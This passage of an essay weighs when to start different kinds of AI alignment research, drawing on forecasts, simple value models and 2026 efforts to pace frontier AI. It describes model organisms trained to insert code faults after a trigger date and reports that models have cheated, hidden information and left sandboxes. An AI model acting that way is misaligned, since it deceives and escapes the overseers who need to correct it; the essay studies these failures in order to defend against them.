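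Ord's timetable has held up well. The survey he cited in 2014 gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and his own median for transformative AI is now 2038. He expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from recruiting, to building flexible resources, to specialist technical work. The year 2026 is halfway between his essay and his current median, so by his reasoning specialist work should now take a growing share of the effort.

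### Three properties that decide the timing

Whether work should start early depends on how many steps must be done in sequence (its serial depth), how relevant it would remain if the guesses behind it were wrong, and how long it takes to produce useful results.

Relevance has two parts. If g is the chance that researchers have guessed the problem correctly, and w is the share of the work's value that survives a wrong guess, then

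q = g + (1 − g)w.

Suppose a team has a 30% chance of guessing correctly. A defence against one imagined attack that keeps 5% of its value after a wrong guess has q = 0.34. A way of testing defences that keeps 80% of its value in that case has q = 0.86. The team is as likely to guess wrong in both cases, but much less of its testing work is wasted when it does.

The ratings below are rough judgements from the histories of RLHF, debate, interpretability and the image defences.

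| Work | Long chain of steps? | Value left after a wrong guess | Time to payoff | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training researchers and building new groups | Partly | High | Several years | Early, unless AI is very near |
| Ways of testing whether a method works | Partly | High | One to three years | Early |
| Basic interpretability | Yes | Medium | Four years or more | Early |
| Ways of checking research done by AI | Partly | High | A year or more | Before AI does most of the research |
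| Monitors and filters for current models | No | Low to medium | Months | Now, with updates for each new model |
| A defence against one imagined attack on one type of model | No | Low | Varies | When attackers start using it |
| Routine engineering for experiments | No | Low | Weeks | When researchers need it |

Specific defences against quantum computers are an exception to the row on imagined attacks. Cryptographers were right to build them decades ahead, because g was close to 1. Alignment researchers can rarely describe a future failure that precisely, so they have looked for ways to lose less when they guess wrong.

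### Models trained to misbehave

A present-day analogue is a failure in current systems that researchers study because it resembles one they expect later. Where no analogue has appeared, researchers can make one, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). They argued that nobody then had strong evidence for the most worrying scenarios, in which an AI deceives its training process or the people who run it. In his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares the method to giving mice a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

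Researchers might train a small model to write sound code until it sees a certain date and to insert faults after that. They can then check whether ordinary safety training removes the habit. Researchers can also use such models to test safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. If an argument would also imply that a model built to misbehave is safe, developers should not rely on it.

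An analogue brings forward M, the date when researchers can begin testing. In the running example, moving M two years earlier allowed a well-prepared team to finish in time.

Experiments are less realistic when researchers deliberately train a bad habit into a model, because that habit may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by itself. One reader of *Model Organisms of Misalignment* commented that experiments that "spoonfeed" the model the bad behaviour aren't very informative. Another, on the Alignment Forum's copy, doubted that the early stages of such work give strong evidence about real systems, but thought the later stages would. A later review there called the approach very fruitful and linked it to two well-known papers, *Sleeper Agents* and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*.

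Papers on deliberately misaligned models can be influential without predicting how real models fail. Researchers can now test their predictions, because models in 2026 have cheated, hidden information and left their sandboxes without anyone training them to. If safety training affects the artificial and natural failures in the same way, the artificial ones are worth trusting as a guide to failures further in the future. Building misaligned models also carries a risk, which grows as the models become more capable.

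### Methods that developers can apply quickly

Another hedge is to choose methods that developers can apply to current systems at short notice. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose several for Google DeepMind. To prevent misuse, a developer would identify dangerous capabilities early, then combine tight security, access limits, monitoring and safety measures in the model itself. They also outline how these measures could support a safety case.

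These methods can be adopted quickly, so they suit a short warning window, as OpenAI's extension of its monitoring in 2026 showed. They are also useful straight away, so their developers lose little if the forecasts are wrong.

A company that relies on methods it can add to a finished model gives up any that would require building AI differently. MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent is an extreme case, because developers could not have added the result to a finished model even if the search had succeeded. Relying on add-on methods works best if later systems resemble current ones, and developers may have to rebuild the mitigations if they don't. It also works better for failures that somebody can detect, since a company cannot quickly fix a hidden aim that its tests miss.

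Interpretability researchers can similarly hedge by choosing tasks on which they can test their methods with current models. For example, they might try to recover a fact that a model has learned to conceal. They know the fact, so they can check the answer and see whether a simpler tool would also have found it. Without such checks, a team can spend a long time on explanations that turn out to be wrong or useless.

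Some research steps have no immediate use. The discovery that neurons mix unrelated concepts did not by itself help anyone complete a task, though later progress depended on it. A team that kept only the work that improved its scores might have dropped that line of research. Testing on tasks with known answers also has the same weakness as testing on planted faults, which are easier to find than natural ones. Amodei hopes for a scan that reveals a wide range of faults. Building one requires some groups to pursue research that takes more steps to become useful, even when it doesn't improve their scores.

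### When to persist and when to try something else

A team that starts early will probably fail for years before it succeeds, if it ever does. It then has to decide whether its approach is bad or the problem is just hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this choice mathematically.

In the model, a researcher can think of a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. Each approach is valid with probability v, and the researcher can't see which ones are. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds. Work on a valid one succeeds at an average rate λ, which is higher if the problem is easy. After K units of work without success, and with a known λ, the chance that an approach is valid is

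v·e^(−λK) / (v·e^(−λK) + 1 − v).

If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on each approach for the same fixed time, then drop it for good. That time is longer if new approaches take a lot of resources to start and shorter if valid ones succeed quickly.

If the problem's difficulty is unknown, each failure also suggests that the problem is hard, which makes earlier failures weaker evidence against the approaches already tried. In Wu's numerical example, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach takes an average of one unit of time to succeed if the problem is hard and half a unit if it is easy. Starting a new approach costs a tenth of the value of success. The best plan is to work on approach 1 until time 1.06 and on approach 2 until 2.12, then divide effort between them until 2.25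 before trying a third.

| Time | Work so far, all without success | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that approach 1 is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50% | 75% |
| 1.06 | Approach 1 | 60% | 41% |
| 2.12 | Both approaches, equally | 69% | 43% |
| 2.25 | Both approaches, slightly longer | 69% | 42% |

The chance that approach 1 is valid rises from 41% to 43% while the researcher works on approach 2. This happens because approach 2's failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and a hard problem would have justified more time on approach 1. The researcher therefore returns to approach 1, and spends longer on the existing approaches each time before adding another. The researcher should keep adding approaches indefinitely if hard problems are solvable, but only up to a maximum number if "hard" means impossible.

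MIRI was in this position when it gave up its main project, and Soares was unsure why it had failed. Wu's model suggests that researchers should revisit such a project if the alternatives also stall. They can do this only if the first team published good records.

The model also discounts later success, which can represent the risk that AI arrives before the research succeeds. Moderate time pressure makes a patient researcher move on to new approaches sooner. Extreme pressure has the opposite effect, because a new approach takes effort immediately and may not succeed in time. Wu shows this for problems of known difficulty. It fits the intuition that a team expecting powerful AI within a year should improve its existing methods.

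Wu also finds that an entrepreneur funded by an investor tends to stay too long with each approach, which the investor can counter by offering the entrepreneur a larger share of early success. Funders of alignment research may face a similar problem, since a group that has built its reputation on one method has reasons to keep pursuing it. But success in Wu's model is unmistakable, while an alignment method can seem to work and fail later, so a funder who rewards early success could end up paying for results that don't hold up.

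### Three projects under two forecasts

Three imaginary projects that could start now illustrate the effect of timelines. The first, extending an existing monitor to all of a company's training runs, would take one year. The second, building tests and a remedy for hidden aims, would take four years. The third, learning how to read a model's aims from its internal workings, would take ten years. The example assumes that each project is worth three times as much as the one before it if it finishes in time, and that each loses 7% of its relevance for every year it takes, the rate derived earlier from Ord's rough estimate.

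Each project's expected worth is its value multiplied by its relevance and its chance of finishing in time. The median is one year in the short forecast and 12 years in the long one.

| Project | Value if in time | Relevance | Worth on the short forecast | Worth on the long forecast | Worth with equal weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 1 year | 1 | 93% | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
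| Tests and remedy, 4 years | 3 | 74% | 0.14 | 1.75 | 0.95 |
| Reading aims, 10 years | 9 | 46% | 0.004 | 2.34 | 1.17 |

The two forecasts produce opposite rankings. Someone who gives the forecasts equal weight should prefer the ten-year project, although it is almost worthless if AI comes soon.

This comparison makes the long project look better than it is, because a team that finishes in one year can start something else. Ten equally good one-year projects in a row would be worth 6.8 on the long forecast, nearly three times as much as the single ten-year project. The ten-year project is worth more only if each short project is worth at least a third less than the one before. That might happen with monitoring, since a company can extend the same monitor only so far. It is less likely for a team that can move freely between many problems. Advocates of long projects therefore have to show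 that a series of short ones could never reach the same result, which brings the question back to serial depth.

### Moving the deadline

People could also try to delay when they need the method. With a one-year median, the four-year project has a 6% chance of finishing in time. A one-year delay would double that chance, and a two-year delay would raise it to 25%.

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His reasons for acting now were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted companies to use the time for operational discipline, interpretability and testing.

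1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that others can verify what the companies do. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to show the failures that mattered. He compared studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Although he now wants to hurry, this is the strongest argument for waiting, and it is right about work that needs a capable model to test on. It does not apply to work that needed no such model, such as closing the gap in debate theory that remained until late 2023. Extra time in 2023 could have gone to such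 problems.

### Preparing to slow down

Agreements to slow down also take time to prepare. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They asked for the ability to impose a pause rather than for a pause itself, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The lead-time argument applies to governance because nobody can negotiate and verify a slowdown agreement in the weeks after an emergency begins.

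The signatories disagreed about much of the rest. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

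Lawmakers who act early can also guess wrong. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected dangerous capabilities but could not tell what form they would take. A detailed law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It asked for mandatory testing only in 2026, once it considered the risks clear. This resembles Ord's division of work, in which general preparation comes before specific measures. Amodei also worried that the first responses were at least a year behind the technology, as usually happens when people wait to see a problem before acting.

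### Obstacles to a slowdown

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September essay within days, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese side dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

Companies also have little reason to be the first to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI added to its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Agreeing to slow down together raises competition law problems. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, US courts could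 treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

Verification may be harder still. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could solve this at a company that lets them in, but not in a rival country's laboratories.

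Amodei estimates that the leading US companies usually stay within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. A delay of one or two years would use up that lead, so it would require either China's agreement or a much larger lead. He proposes tighter chip controls to widen the lead. The New Indian Express counters with a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses while its rival sprints to catch up. In that model, the rival stops sprinting if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but not if its supply of chips falls.

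### What companies have done so far

Anthropic has taken a small step alone. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment. He called the delay "substantial" given how close the competition is, and said it would be extended if the company was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued. OpenAI's leaders responded to the announcement the same day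 by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much. No outsider saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it kept releasing products all autumn. Outside evaluators were supposed to settle such questions, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

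Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for 14 days in research aimed at making future models more capable, and Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If each 60-to-90-day wait delayed the next model by its full length, it would take four to six generations of models to gain one year.

Even if Anthropic's six weeks delayed the whole industry, the four-year project's chance of finishing in time on the short forecast would rise only from 6.3% to 6.8%, and the one-year project's would rise from 50% to 54%. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sign of agents on the internet and the attack on Hugging Face. In that time a company can extend its monitoring and repair known weaknesses, but it will have to choose from methods that already exist.
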